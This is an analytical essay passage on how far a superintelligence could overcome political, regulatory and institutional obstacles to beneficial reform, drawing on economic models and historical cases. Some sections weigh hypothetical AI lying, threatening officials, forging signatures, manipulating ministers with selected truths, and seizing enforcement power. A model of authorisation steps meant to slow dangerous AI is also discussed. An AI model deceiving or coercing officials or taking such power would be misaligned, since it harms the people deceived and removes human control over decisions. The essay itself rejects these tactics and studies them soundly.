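Cowen and Dourado mostly reason from AI that assists people. A superintelligence could also do the work itself, including the management. In *The Great Inflection?*, a 2023 debate with the economist Matt Clancy, the researcher Tamay Besiroglu argued that AI able to perform most or all human tasks, from running companies to designing experiments, would break the historical pattern. Electricity and computers had not fully replaced human workers, so growth still depended on how many people there were. AI workers run on chips, so investors can add more of them by buying more chips. As AI took over more tasks, the ones that still needed people would become more valuable, and companies would focus on automating them.

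Besiroglu gave a 65% chance of explosive growth once AI could do the vast majority of human work. He defined explosive growth as at least ten times the past century's rate for at least a decade. Clancy gave it a 10 to 20% chance. He said companies have always had a reason to automate whatever slows them down, and they spend far more on research than they used to, yet US growth has stayed at around 2% a year for more than a century. Both agreed that explosive growth would probably require automation to speed up sharply or become complete.

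When Hellermark asked whether AIs could solve their own bottlenecks, Cowen replied that some sectors might come to involve only AI, but not most of the economy in the next 20 or 30 years. He thinks people will still have to accept legal liability, do physical work and deal with politics. But he was assuming a world without general-purpose humanoid robots, which a superintelligence might well be able to design.

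A company run entirely by AI would avoid the O-ring problem internally, since it would have no committee of professors or manager who disliked the software. But it would still need the local planning board's permission to build. An AI could also run the planning board and might clear routine applications within hours, but elected officials would first have to give it that job. Even then, it could not cast a legislator's vote or drop a neighbour's lawsuit. These obstacles are only part of Cowen's list, so a superintelligence might achieve much more than he expects, but they include most of the veto points that stop contested reforms.

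### Reforms that nobody enacts

A cleverer plan may add little to contested reforms, because good plans already exist. Arena Magazine's *Life, Liberty, and Superintelligence* (2025), a reply to Amodei, makes this argument about American health care and military procurement. An AI might have creative ideas for fixing them, but many people have had such ideas over the decades. According to the article, a lack of political will holds back reform, "and it is not obvious that intelligence itself solves this bottleneck."

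Dourado, for example, proposed giving geothermal energy the same exemption from lengthy environmental review that oil and gas drilling already had. He told questioners that such fixes are rarely enacted, and that getting a few enacted in a lifetime makes for a successful career. But when a reader in the same session asked how to make clinical trials ten times cheaper, and said that nobody seemed to know, Dourado agreed that it seemed very hard and could only point to some articles. The argument from political will is therefore convincing for geothermal permits or housing, where reformers know what they want, but less convincing for clinical trials, where a superintelligence might supply a plan that nobody has.

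Political will can also depend on the plan. People often oppose a reform because they would lose from it, and a better version might compensate them. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that many mutually beneficial deals never happen because nobody discovers them, negotiating them costs too much, or one side can't credibly promise to keep its word. They expect AI brokers could arrange many of these deals. For instance, homeowners who object to a power line might accept it in return for a share of the revenue.

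A reform that made everyone richer could still anger the people whose expertise it devalued, and many of them work in the institutions that would have to carry it out. Cowen expects lawyers, consultants and other highly educated professionals to lose status because of AI, and he said in May 2026 that people who lose status suffer more than the winners gain.

### Advice that leaders cannot or will not use

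A superintelligence can't advise officials who aren't allowed to use it. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that civil servants who do sensitive work in the United States or Britain can't easily use the most powerful public AI models. Procurement rules and worries about data privacy could keep political leaders from using advanced AI at a critical moment. This obstacle looks fairly easy to remove if governments start before a crisis, because they could waive some of the rules, sign confidentiality agreements with AI companies and train their staff.

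Leaders might follow a superintelligence's advice only when it appealed to them. Impartial experts are already available, but MacAskill and Moorhouse say that governments choose advisers largely for loyalty, personal acquaintance and shared ideology. MacAskill and Moorhouse also worry that people who know that AI can argue for anything will become more stubborn and reject sound arguments along with false ones. This could be a particular problem for a superintelligence, since its most valuable ideas may be those that no human can check unaided.

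An AI could earn trust by making forecasts that people can later check. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this trust might extend to more controversial questions. A minister would also have a reason to listen if rivals who followed the advice visibly did better. This would probably work best where results come quickly, such as when deciding where to send vaccine doses. A minister would have much less reason to listen to advice on a pension reform that takes 30 years to show benefits, because voters would judge her before seeing the results.

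### What a planner cannot know

The arguments so far assume that the AI knows what would be best but has trouble achieving it. Twentieth-century economists debated whether any central planner could know what would be best. In 1920 Ludwig von Mises argued that a socialist state could not plan rationally because, without markets for machines and materials, it would have no prices to show whether a ton of steel was worth more in a bridge or a tractor. Oskar Lange answered in the 1930s that planners could find the right prices by trial and error, raising them wherever shortages appeared.

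Friedrich Hayek objected that nobody could collect the knowledge that planners need. It is scattered among millions of people, who each know things like which ship is sailing half empty or which machine is idle. Prices let people use this knowledge without gathering it in one place. For example, when tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and people all over the world use less of it without having to know why.

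Lange later wrote that a computer could solve the planner's equations in less than a second. This answers only part of Hayek's objection, because the computer would still need the right data, and some of the data do not exist until people make a choice. A mother may not know whether she would give up a morning's wages for a fourth dose of malaria vaccine until that morning. People also have a reason to exaggerate their needs when a planner is handing things out, whereas a price makes them give something up. Economists may be neglecting this side of the problem. According to the Bennett School of Public Policy, almost all economic studies of AI focus on how it could raise productivity, and few examine what people would want the extra productivity for.

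A superintelligence could nevertheless gather far more local knowledge than any ministry Hayek had in mind. It could ask every parent who missed a clinic appointment why, in her own language, and change the clinic's opening hours the same week. It might predict some people's choices better than they could themselves. But if companies and citizens had powerful AI of their own, they would also become harder to predict, so the planner's task would become harder as its abilities grew.

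Hayek's argument applies mainly to a ruler that replaces markets and local decisions with its own. An adviser or a law-abiding agent can still use prices and learn from people's refusals. In the malaria pilots, bus fares kept parents away from the clinic, and a ruler that ordered families to go might never have found that out.

### What honesty rules out

Suppose the AI does know best, but a health minister still refuses to approve a vaccine because he fears blame for a rare side effect. The quickest ways past him might be to tell him there is no risk, threaten him with a scandal or forge his signature. A benevolent AI, by definition, will do none of these. It can show him the true figures, propose a compensation fund, offer to take public responsibility for the advice, or wait for the next minister, but any of these may take longer, and may fail. A more capable AI also gives up more by refusing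 to lie and threaten, because a superintelligence could do both far more effectively than any human.

An AI with scruples might also lose influence. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine AI advisers that refuse to help a politician pursue narrow self-interest and advise only on how to benefit society. A politician worried about the next election might switch to a more obliging system. They assume that users in an open market will prefer honest and reliable models, which would help scrupulous advisers keep their influence. But a user who wants his AI to be honest with him may be happy for it to deceive other people.

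Honesty also has advantages, because ministers who knew that an AI never lied could rely on its promises and its statements about safety. That would make it easier to strike deals that now fail for lack of trust. An AI that lied might persuade one minister but lose the trust of all of them when the lie came out. Refusing to deceive would therefore probably limit an AI most in a sudden emergency and least over decades of dealing with the same governments. These advantages depend on people being able to tell an honest AI from a skilful liar, which would also claim to be honest.

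How much institutions would limit a benevolent AI depends partly on which kinds of persuasion it refuses to use. An AI that never lies could still choose which true facts to show a minister, and when, according to their effect on that minister. With superhuman skill, it might persuade the minister to sign almost anything. An AI that refused to manipulate people even with true statements would give up much of its persuasive advantage, and human constraints would limit it more. It might also struggle to distinguish manipulation from explanation, since anyone who explains something has to choose which facts to mention.

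## Models of delay and of political opposition

Simple arithmetic supports much of Cowen's verbal argument about bottlenecks. Suppose a new drug takes four years of research, four of clinical trials, and two of regulatory review and rollout. If AI makes the research 100 times faster, that stage takes about two weeks, and the drug reaches patients in 6.04 years instead of ten, or 1.66 times as fast. Infinitely fast research would raise that figure only to 1.67.

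Once AI has shortened the rest of the project, the two years of review and rollout make up a third of its length instead of a fifth. Abolishing them would save two years in either case, but a regulator responsible for a third of the wait may well face more pressure to hurry.

This calculation covers a single drug. Researchers who work 100 times faster can also produce 100 times as many drugs. If trials and reviews can run in parallel, each drug still takes about six years, but far more of them arrive. If they can't, a queue forms, as Amodei predicts. An agency that can review 50 drugs a year but receives 100 adds 50 to its backlog each year, so new drugs wait longer and longer.

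### How much the unautomated part matters

The drug calculation is an example of Amdahl's law from computer science, under which the parts of a job that don't speed up limit how fast the whole job can go. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), the economist Benjamin Jones built a more general model of research that includes this law as a special case. In his model, progress depends on the share of tasks AI performs, how well it performs them, and how strongly the slow tasks hold back the rest.

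In his main example, bottlenecks are as strong as in Amdahl's law. Inputs other than labour, such as computers, microscopes and buildings, make up about a third of research spending. If all these inputs became infinitely productive, research would go only 2.25 times as fast.

That is still more than the factor of 1.5 that Amdahl's law alone would give for removing a third of the work. The laboratory can then spend the freed third of its budget on the remaining tasks, which brings another factor of 1.5. This second gain exists only where more spending speeds up the work. A laboratory can hire more technicians, but it can't pay to shorten a legal notice period. Where the remaining tasks are waits of that kind, 1.5 is the better estimate.

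In the model, AI speeds up progress far more when it also takes over work that people now do. If infinitely capable AI took over a quarter of the researchers' own tasks, progress could be at most four times as fast, and if it took over 90%, at most 225 times. For progress to be ten times as fast, AI would have to take over about half. In the model, then, the range of tasks an AI can do matters more than how well it does a few of them.

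The evidence that bottlenecks are this strong is suggestive but indirect. Jones relies on his earlier study with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which estimated bottlenecks of about this strength in the median scientific field. That study compared teams of people, so its result may not apply to machines. He also points to his own field, economics, where a computer can do in a minute a calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet progress in the field has not sped up nearly as much.

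Nearly the same mathematics can support a much more optimistic conclusion. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, calculate that world output could rise a hundredfold even if 10% of tasks stayed unautomated. They admit that nobody knows the right percentage, and that the increase might take decades. Like Shulman, they think regulation is unlikely to prevent very fast growth, because the rewards for allowing it would be so large.

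Their hundredfold gain also has two parts. Output rises tenfold because 90% of the work no longer takes up time, and tenfold again because all the freed workers and machines move into the remaining 10%. If that 10% consisted of votes, consents and statutory waits, extra workers would not help and the gain would be tenfold, which is still very large. Human constraints must therefore make up a large share of the whole process, as they do in the drug example, to limit the total gain to about a factor of two.

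In *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, a Brookings Institution working paper, Kording and Marinescu (2025) model the economy as having a physical part and an intelligence part. Intelligence makes physical tools less wasteful, but once the tools work at their "physical and institutional limits", more intelligence adds nothing. They call this *intelligence saturation*. In a school, for example, AI could improve the teaching materials, but a teacher would still have to use them with a room full of children.

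The height of the ceiling depends on how easily intelligence can replace physical inputs. Economists measure this by the *elasticity of substitution*, and output has a ceiling only if the elasticity is below one. Nobody has measured this elasticity directly, so Kording and Marinescu borrow a value of 0.6 from studies of labour and machinery in American manufacturing. At that value, if the intelligence and physical parts of the economy start out equal in size and importance, unlimited intelligence could raise output to about 2.8 times its starting level.

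This ceiling holds only while the physical part stays fixed, and a superintelligence might design better robots and factories. The model also treats institutional limits as if they were physical ones, but a licensing board's timetable depends on what its members and the legislature decide, and they might change their minds.

### Adding authorisation steps

*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) is the most direct attempt to model officials' permission. Luuk, a researcher at Pfizer and the University of Tartu, wanted to know which safeguards would slow a dangerous AI. His simulated agents try only to make discoveries, so the results apply equally to a benevolent AI.

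In Luuk's digital scenario, an agent searches through 100 real hypotheses mixed with 900 worthless ones. It starts with ten of the real ones confirmed, and it can test some of the others only after confirming the ones they build on. Every test takes one unit of time, regardless of the agent's intelligence. Luuk defines intelligence as the probability that the agent picks the best available hypothesis instead of choosing at random, and sets it at 10% for an ordinary agent and 90% for a superintelligent one.

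A formula gives the stronger agent's expected advantage. Let b1 and b2 be the intelligence of the stronger and the weaker agent, and let r be the share of available hypotheses that would work. An agent finds a good hypothesis either by choosing well or, failing that, by luck, so its chance of success on each test is b + (1 − b)r. The advantage M is the ratio of the two agents' chances:

M = (b1 + (1 − b1)r) / (b2 + (1 − b2)r)

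If every hypothesis works, r and M are both 1, because greater intelligence cannot improve the choice. If hardly any hypotheses work, M approaches b1/b2, which is 9 for these two agents. The ceiling is this low largely because the ordinary agent is assumed to choose well one time in ten already. If it chose well only about once in a thousand times, the ceiling would be about 1,000.

In the simulation, the ordinary agent finished in 90.3 units of time and the superintelligent one in 10.5, making it 8.6 times as fast. Luuk then added authorisation steps to ten hypotheses that many others depended on, so that each took 20 times as long to test. The times rose to 146 and 51.5, which left the superintelligent agent 2.8 times as fast. In a physical scenario, with much slower tests and proportionally shorter authorisation delays, its speed advantage fell from 8.9 to 5.5 times.

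Luuk concludes that such steps slow superintelligent agents disproportionately. This is true in relative terms, since the superintelligent agent took almost five times as long with authorisation steps as without them, and the ordinary agent only 1.6 times as long. But the ordinary agent lost more time, about 56 units against 41, and the superintelligent agent with the steps still finished well before the ordinary agent without them.

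The formula shows why the ratio shrinks. If b1 = 0.9, b2 = 0.1 and r = 0.1, the stronger agent succeeds on 91% of its tests and the weaker one on 19%, a ratio of 4.8. On average they need 1.1 and 5.3 tests for each success. If each success also requires a permit that takes as long as ten tests, the total times become equivalent to 11.1 and 15.3 tests, and the ratio falls to about 1.4. Both agents lose the same amount of time, but the loss is proportionally larger for the stronger one because it needed less time before.

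However, this assumes that intelligence cannot shorten the wait, which is the point in dispute. Suppose the stronger agent writes such a clear application that its permit takes as long as one test instead of ten. It then needs 2.1 units for each success, while the weaker agent still needs 15.3. That is a 7.3-fold advantage, larger than the one it had with no permits. If a superintelligence were good at obtaining permission, more bureaucracy could increase its lead over everyone else.

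Luuk acknowledges that fixed testing times are the strongest assumption in his model. He defends them by arguing that a faster testing method would itself need testing. This argument is reasonable for experiments but doesn't carry over to permits. For permits, he relies on good design, such as requiring several people to approve separately so that manipulating one isn't enough. But a benevolent AI with a strong application might honestly convince all of them. His model therefore fits a statutory waiting period much better than it fits an official who can approve whenever she is satisfied.

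### Voting against a gain

Treating the delay as a fixed length of time also leaves out the possibility that people don't want the change, sometimes because they wrongly expect to lose from it. *Resistance to Reform* (Fernandez and Rodrik, 1991) examines why governments so often fail to adopt policies that would make their countries richer. It finds that sensible voters can reject a reform that would benefit most of them.

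Suppose a reform needs a majority of 100 voters. Forty know they will each gain 1 unit of income. Of the remaining voters, 20 will gain 1 unit and 40 will lose 1, but none of them knows which group she is in. Each has a one-in-three chance of gaining and a two-in-three chance of losing, so on average she expects to lose a third of a unit. These 60 uncertain voters all vote no and the reform fails, although it would have benefited 60 of the 100 voters and raised total income by 20 units.

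The voters in this example are rational, aren't afraid of risk, and know how many people would win and lose. The reform fails only because some of them don't know which group they would be in. If an AI could tell each voter her own outcome, the 20 winners who hadn't known would join the 40 who had, and the reform would pass by 60 votes to 40.

The forecasts would not have to be very accurate. If the AI was right about each of the 60 uncertain voters 70% of the time, it would tell 26 of them to expect a gain. Of those 26, 14 would actually gain, so voting yes would be a slightly favourable bet for them. With their support, the reform would get 66 votes. The forecasts would help as long as they were right more than two-thirds of the time and voters believed them.

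Such forecasts could be difficult, though. Fernandez and Rodrik model a country that lowers its tariffs, so some workers would be better off changing industry. A worker learns how well she would do in the new industry only after paying to train for it. An AI could not look this up and would have to predict her success in a job she had never tried. It might predict this better than she could by studying many similar people.

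Accurate predictions can also defeat a good reform. Take another 100 voters, of whom ten know that they will gain 9 units each. Of the remaining 90, 20 will gain 9 and 70 will lose 2. If none of the 90 knows which group she is in, each expects a small gain on average, and all 100 vote in favour. The reform raises total income by 130 units. But if an AI tells everyone beforehand whether they will gain or lose, the 70 losers vote no and the reform fails. An honest AI that favoured the reform would be in an awkward position, since it could save the reform only by withholding information that 70 people would want.

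So uncertainty can help or hurt a reform in a single vote, but over time it favours the status quo. Voters who mistakenly accept a reform find out who has lost and can repeal it, while voters who mistakenly reject one learn nothing and will probably reject it again. Voters who expect a repeal may also refuse a reform they would have accepted as permanent, because it isn't worth retraining for a job that may disappear after the next election.

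A later comment with the same title, *Resistance to Reform* (2004), weakens this last point somewhat. It uses the same model to argue that reforms may last because people move into the activities that gain from a reform and then vote to keep it, even if they would have rejected it at the start with full knowledge. A superintelligence that helped people retrain quickly might therefore help a reform survive.

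### Promises to the losers

Compensation can win support for a reform that voters would reject if they knew in advance who would lose. In the second example, the 30 winners together gain 270 units. They could pay each of the 70 losers 3 units and still keep 2 each, which would leave everyone better off. The losers could trust this promise because they would be a majority and could vote to continue the payments.

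A promise works less well in the first example. The 60 winners could offer each of the 40 losers a little more than 1 unit and still gain from the reform. But once the reform had passed and everyone knew whether she had won or lost, the 60 could vote to stop paying. The uncertain voters would foresee this and might still vote no. Fernandez and Rodrik note that the later majority has a reason to break such promises.

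The 40 voters who are sure to gain could avoid this problem by paying each of the 60 uncertain voters slightly more than a third of a unit before the vote. That would cost the 40 just over half of their gains, and nobody would have to trust a promise. An AI could calculate the amounts and arrange a loan against the future income. But the payments would cover only the average loss, so some of the 60 would still end up poorer than before.

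Even if everyone trusted an AI to keep its own promises, it couldn't make promises on behalf of a future parliament. To guarantee the payments against a hostile majority, it would need to control money or force that the majority could not reach, which would concentrate power. A small trust fund might do little harm, but later voters would find it hard to overrule an AI that could enforce every promise their country had ever made.

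### Rulers who would lose power

Many rulers have kept out new industries even though they could have gained by taxing them. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Political Losers as a Barrier to Economic Development*, explain this by distinguishing people who lose income from people who lose power. A group that loses income but keeps its power can use that power to take a share of the gains, while a group without power can't stop the change. Serious obstruction therefore comes from people who hold power and expect the change to take it away.

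In their model, the ruler owns a monopoly business and a rival has a better technology, which the ruler can keep out at a cost C. Let q be his chance of staying in power if he blocks it and s his chance if he allows it. While in power he collects T from the citizens. He earns a profit P from his own business if he blocks the rival, and he can collect a tax R from the rival if he allows it in and remains in power. He blocks the new technology if

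(q − s)T + P − sR > C

Suppose T is 10, P is 2, R is 5 and C is 1. If a ruler is certain to stay in power whatever he does, q and s are both 1 and the left side is −3, so he lets the rival in and taxes it. If allowing the technology would cut his chance of staying in power from 90% to 50%, the left side is 3.5 and he blocks it.

A better technology might change his mind. If the rival were productive enough to raise R above 10, he would accept the risk and let it in. But if power were worth more to him, say T were 100, R would have to exceed 82. If allowing the technology meant certain loss of power, s would be zero and R would not affect his decision, because he would expect to collect none of the wealth the technology created.

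Acemoglu and Robinson argue that a ruler couldn't rely on the promise of a generous pension for giving up power, because once he had lost power he couldn't make the new government pay. If he were paid in advance, he could take the money and stay. A superintelligence might find a guarantor that both sides trusted, but there may not be one.

Acemoglu and Robinson's *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (2006) presents a later model in which rulers who face strong political competition tend to adopt new technologies, because they are likely to be replaced if they don't. Firmly entrenched rulers adopt them too, because they have little to fear. The rulers who obstruct them are those in between, who face limited competition but feel threatened. A threat from abroad can make such rulers more willing to modernise, which fits Shulman's argument about military rivalry.

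The 2006 model assumes that new technology makes a ruler easier to replace. Acemoglu and Robinson say that without this assumption, rulers would never block new technology. Advanced AI may not fit the assumption, because it could give a ruler better surveillance and replace soldiers or officials who might disobey him. He might then welcome it, and the country would get the technology and perhaps cures and growth, but its citizens would find it harder to remove him. A benevolent AI that overcame a ruler's resistance by making him feel safe could therefore make power concentration worse.

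### Many vetoes and organised interests

In democracies, many people usually have the power to stop a reform. The political scientist George Tsebelis argues in *Veto Players* (2002) that a government's ability to change policy depends on both how many people or bodies must agree and how far apart their preferences are.

For example, suppose a country spends 5% of its budget on health. Its parliament would like 7% and its president 8%, and each will accept any figure closer to its own ideal than 5% is. Parliament will accept anything between 5% and 9%, and the president anything between 5% and 11%, so they can agree to raise spending to any figure below 9%. Adding a second chamber that wants 7.5% makes no difference, because it would accept all of those increases too. But a coalition partner that wants 4% would reject every increase, however well the AI designed it.

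The AI would have to change what the partner wants or offer it something else. If the partner opposes the spending because it wrongly believes the clinics are useless, good evidence might be enough. If it would rather spend the money on roads, the AI could look for a deal that included both. Real politics has many issues, not just the one in this example, so a skilled negotiator has more room than the model suggests. There may still be no deal that everyone prefers to the present policy.

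Intelligence could help a great deal when a project faces many mild obstacles. If ten separate bodies must approve it, and each has an independent 90% chance of doing so, the chance that all ten approve is 35%. An AI that raised each body's chance to 99% by preparing better applications would raise the overall chance to 90%. But if one of the ten was certain to refuse, the project would fail even if the AI improved its chances with the other nine.

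The economist Mancur Olson explained why small groups make some of those refusals at the public's expense. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), he argued that large groups organise badly because each member benefits from a campaign whether or not she contributes to it. A rule might earn each of 1,000 companies a million dollars a year and cost each of 300 million people five dollars. The public would lose $1.5 billion a year, while the companies would gain $1 billion. Yet each company would have good reason to hire a lobbyist, and few people would spend an evening fighting the rule to save five dollars.

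In *The Rise and Decline of Nations* (1982), Olson extended the argument to whole countries. He argued that stable societies accumulate organised groups that defend their own privileges and make it harder to adopt new technologies and move resources to where they are most useful. If he was right, the rich, peaceful democracies where AI companies now operate may be among the harder places to reform.

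AI could reduce the public's disadvantage. An AI assistant could notice the five-dollar cost, explain it and write to a legislator for almost nothing. It could also arrange pledges that take effect only when enough other people have signed, so that nobody contributes to a hopeless campaign. But the companies would have AI too, and they would still care far more about the result. Legislators who received millions of machine-written letters might also stop taking letters seriously.

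Acemoglu and Robinson are sceptical that groups protecting their incomes can hold back major economic change. They say there are relatively few examples, and ask why a group strong enough to block a technology wouldn't let it in and tax the gains. This is a good objection when one group controls the state. Where many people hold separate vetoes, they can often block a change without being able to tax the gains. A homeowner may be able to delay a power line for years by going to court, but she can't tax the electricity it would carry. Paying her to agree might help, but other homeowners might then object in order to be paid.

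### Which causes of resistance intelligence could remove

A superintelligence could probably reduce resistance most where it comes from missing knowledge. It could identify the people who would gain from a reform and tell them so, find deals nobody had thought of, and show an official that a risk was smaller than she feared. It could also take over much of the work of applying, reviewing and organising. All of this would require people to trust it, and some of the knowledge would make reforms less popular, as the second voting example shows.

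A benevolent superintelligence could do less about distrust of other people's promises. Paying in advance, dividing a reform into small steps and building a reputation over several years can all help. None of these requires superhuman intelligence, though an AI might use them more skilfully than people do. But where a promise has to bind a future government, somebody must have the authority to hold that government to it. Greater intelligence would not give an AI that authority, and a benevolent AI would not seize it.

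Conflicts over power and status are harder still to resolve, because one person's gain is another's loss even when new technology makes everybody richer. A ruler who values his position above any income, or a profession that values being the one people consult, may fully understand an offer of compensation and turn it down. Some people also refuse on principle. Someone who believes it is wrong to alter a wild species would not accept a gene drive in return for money, though an honest argument might still change her mind.

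In practice, an AI might find it hard to tell these causes apart. A minister who fears for his job is more likely to say that the vaccine data are incomplete than to admit his fear. The AI could test this by supplying the data. If he then approves the vaccine, the missing data were probably the obstacle. If he raises a new objection each time the AI answers one, more data are unlikely to help, and the AI would do better to ask what he would lose by approving the vaccine.

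## Historical cases of resistance to beneficial change

Acemoglu and Robinson developed their theory of political losers partly to explain the actions of rulers, especially the emperors of Austria and Russia in the early nineteenth century. Both governments held back railways and factories, even though these could have made their empires richer and militarily stronger.

### Emperors and railways

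Francis I ruled the Austrian Empire until his death in 1835. In *Why Nations Fail* (2012), Acemoglu and Robinson describe how his government banned new factories in Vienna in 1802 because it did not want poor workers to gather in the capital. When promoters brought him a plan for a steam railway, he rejected it because he feared it would bring revolution. The empire opened a railway between Linz and Budweis in 1832, but horses pulled the carriages. The year after Francis died, his successor's government approved a steam line north from Vienna.

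In Russia, Tsar Nicholas I's finance minister, Egor Kankrin, thought that railways would waste capital and encourage restless, pointless travel. In 1842 Nicholas overruled most of his ministers and ordered a line from St Petersburg to Moscow, partly because it could carry troops. But in 1849 his government restricted new factories in Moscow for fear of a large working class. Russia then lost the Crimean War of 1853–56, in which it moved supplies across the southern plains by cart while Britain and France brought theirs by steamship. The next tsar freed the serfs and encouraged railway building. Russia had about 1,600 km of track in 1860 and more than 20,000 km by 1880.

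The delay had other causes besides fear of losing power. Russia was poor and its distances were enormous, so Kankrin's worry about the expense was reasonable, and nobody can say how much growth was lost to the emperors' fears alone. But it is hard to see how a better railway plan would have persuaded Francis, who already understood what railways could do and disliked it. Resistance ended in Austria when he died and in Russia after it lost a war, events that a benevolent AI could have waited for but not arranged.

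### Golden Rice

A shortage of vitamin A blinds children and makes them more likely to die of infections such as measles. Ordinary rice plants make beta-carotene, which the human body turns into vitamin A, in their leaves but not in the grain. In 1999 a team led by the biologists Ingo Potrykus and Peter Beyer added genes that switched on production in the grain, which turned it yellow. The developers hoped to have commercial varieties of this "Golden Rice" by 2002. Wesseler and Zilberman (2014), in *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition*, blame the regulation of genetically modified crops for most of the delay since then.

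The Philippines came closest to adopting the rice. PhilRice, the government's rice institute, applied for field trials in February 2017, according to a later Court of Appeals decision. Regulators cleared the rice as food in 2019 and allowed commercial planting in July 2021, and farmers began growing it. In October 2022 Greenpeace Southeast Asia and MASIPAG, a network of farmers and scientists, asked the courts to stop it. The Court of Appeals revoked the permit in April 2024 over the lack of "full scientific certainty" about the crop's effects, as Jane Bautista reported in the Philippine Daily Inquirer. PhilRice appealed, but the Supreme Court had not ruled by June 2026, according to Olvera's *Golden Rice Delay Dashboard* (2026). No country grows the rice commercially, and Bangladesh has left an application undecided since 2017.

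A superintelligence could give a court much better evidence, but no evidence can prove that a plant will never do harm, so a judge who insists on full certainty can block any new crop. Still, courts change their minds. In December 2015 the Philippine Supreme Court stopped field tests of a genetically modified eggplant and all new permits for genetically modified crops, then reversed itself the next year, as Domingo reported in *SC reverses ruling on Bt 'talong' tests*. In April 2026 regulators approved a modified rice enriched with iron and zinc. *The Future of Food and Law II* (2026), from ISAAA, an organisation that promotes crop biotechnology, puts the standard official review at 35 to 40 working days. By June 2026, however, the lawsuit over Golden Rice, a different modified rice, had lasted more than three and a half years.

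MASIPAG also opposes the new iron-zinc rice, only partly for safety reasons. It told Davao Today, in *MASIPAG flags biosafety concerns over approval of iron-zinc enriched rice* (2026), that corporations would own the seeds, that farmers could fall into debt, and that malnutrition comes from poverty and low wages, which a new crop will not fix. Better safety data would not answer these objections. MASIPAG also opposes Golden Rice, even though its developers already license it free of charge to poor farmers.

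Estimates of the harm from delaying Golden Rice depend heavily on their assumptions. Wesseler and Zilberman put it at about 1.4 million years of life lost in India alone over a decade. Assuming that a government approves a crop when it thinks the benefits exceed the costs, they inferred that Indian officials must have perceived at least $199 million a year in otherwise unobserved costs, which they attribute to political opposition. Olvera estimates that the delay caused about 106,000 child deaths in eleven countries between 2006 and 2024, three-quarters of them in India. That number seems too high because, in the model, Golden Rice would have saved about 10,300 lives in 2021, when the Global Burden of Disease project attributed only about 17,000 deaths worldwide to vitamin A deficiency.

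Both estimates also assume that the rice was ready for farmers, which the anthropologist Glenn Davis Stone and the rice researcher Dominic Glover dispute. Their paper *Disembedding grain* (2016) argues that the main obstacle was the difficulty of breeding the trait into varieties that grow well in the Philippines. They found little evidence that activists were to blame, according to WashU's *Genetically modified Golden Rice falls short on lifesaving promises*. After surveying and interviewing more than 115 Filipino rice farmers, they concluded that most commercial growers would not plant it and might need to be paid to do so. They also pointed out, in WashU's *No clear path for Golden Rice to reach consumers*, that the Philippines had meanwhile used ordinary nutrition programmes to halve vitamin A deficiency among children.

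These explanations overlap, because strict rules on field trials also slow breeding, and protesters destroyed a Philippine test plot in 2013. The court has clearly blocked the rice since 2024, but opponents probably caused a smaller share of the delay before 2017, when the plants still needed work. A superintelligence might have finished that work in months, in which case political opposition would have caused nearly all of the remaining delay.

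### Reactors in the United States and South Korea

American builders needed between three and five years for the reactors they finished in the 1960s. By the end of the 1970s, similar reactors usually needed 12 to 17 years. Costs, in 2010 dollars, rose from roughly $1,000 per kilowatt of capacity to nearly $11,000 for some reactors finished after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* (Pielke, 2026) reports these figures and compares them with South Korea's, where costs fell from about $3,500 per kilowatt for the first commercial reactor, begun in 1972, to $1,690 for reactors begun in 1997. The latest South Korean reactors in the data cost between about $1,800 and $2,100 per kilowatt.

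Pielke, who writes for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argues that the American increase was a policy choice. The number of regulatory guides on reactor design and construction grew from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978, and regulators often applied new rules to plants already under construction. Builders sometimes had to tear out finished work and redo it. Reactors under construction at the time of the Three Mile Island accident had a median cost 2.8 times that of earlier ones. South Korea settled on a standard design in 1984, and its state-owned utility built it repeatedly. *Why are Megaprojects, Including Nuclear Power Plants, Delivered Overbudget and Late?* (2018) reports that the standard Korean plant consistently took five to six years.

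The comparison has weaknesses. Most of the cost data come from a study of 349 reactors in seven countries, summarised in the Breakthrough Institute's *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*. *A Reply to "Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors"* (Koomey, Hultman and Grubler, 2016) objects that the Korean numbers come from the utility itself and that no independent body has audited them. It also objects that the study uses *overnight cost*, which excludes interest during construction. The two newest American reactors, at Vogtle in Georgia, cost about $35 billion in total, but their overnight cost was only about $24 billion.

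Politics doesn't explain the whole American decline either. According to Koomey and colleagues, 40% of US reactor cancellations came before Three Mile Island, when the industry already faced economic trouble and unsteady growth in demand. Much of Vogtle's overrun came from faulty components, late deliveries and a workforce that had not built a reactor for 30 years. Even so, the cost gap between Vogtle and the latest Korean plants is roughly four to one, so a large correction for such factors would still leave a gap.

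*Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions from Historical and Projected Nuclear Power* (Kharecha and Hansen, 2013) estimated that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths worldwide by replacing fuels that pollute the air. Not building more reactors therefore probably led to deaths, though how many depends on what people burned instead.

South Korea was a dictatorship until 1987, but it began building its cheapest reactors ten years after it became a democracy, which suggests that cheap reactors don't require a government that can ignore its citizens. It had a single buyer, a repeated design and rules that stayed fairly stable during construction, all of which a democracy can choose. An AI working as an engineer could find design errors before construction began, but only the legislature or the regulator could prevent the rules from changing partway through.

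### Smallpox

Smallpox is the best-known case of resistance that reformers overcame. A vaccine had existed since 1796, but the disease was still killing roughly two million people a year in the 1960s. The Soviet Union proposed worldwide eradication in 1958, and the WHO's member states adopted the goal a year later but provided little money. In 1966 they approved a special budget of $2.4 million by only two votes, because several governments doubted that eradication was possible. The intensified campaign began in 1967. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in October 1977, and the WHO declared the disease eradicated in 1980.

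The smallpox campaign succeeded partly because it came to need fewer people's cooperation. Early plans aimed to vaccinate at least 80% of each population. Field teams then found that they could stop an outbreak by quickly finding each patient and vaccinating the people around them. This is a good example of the lawful "routing around" that Amodei expects from AI, although human epidemiologists devised it.

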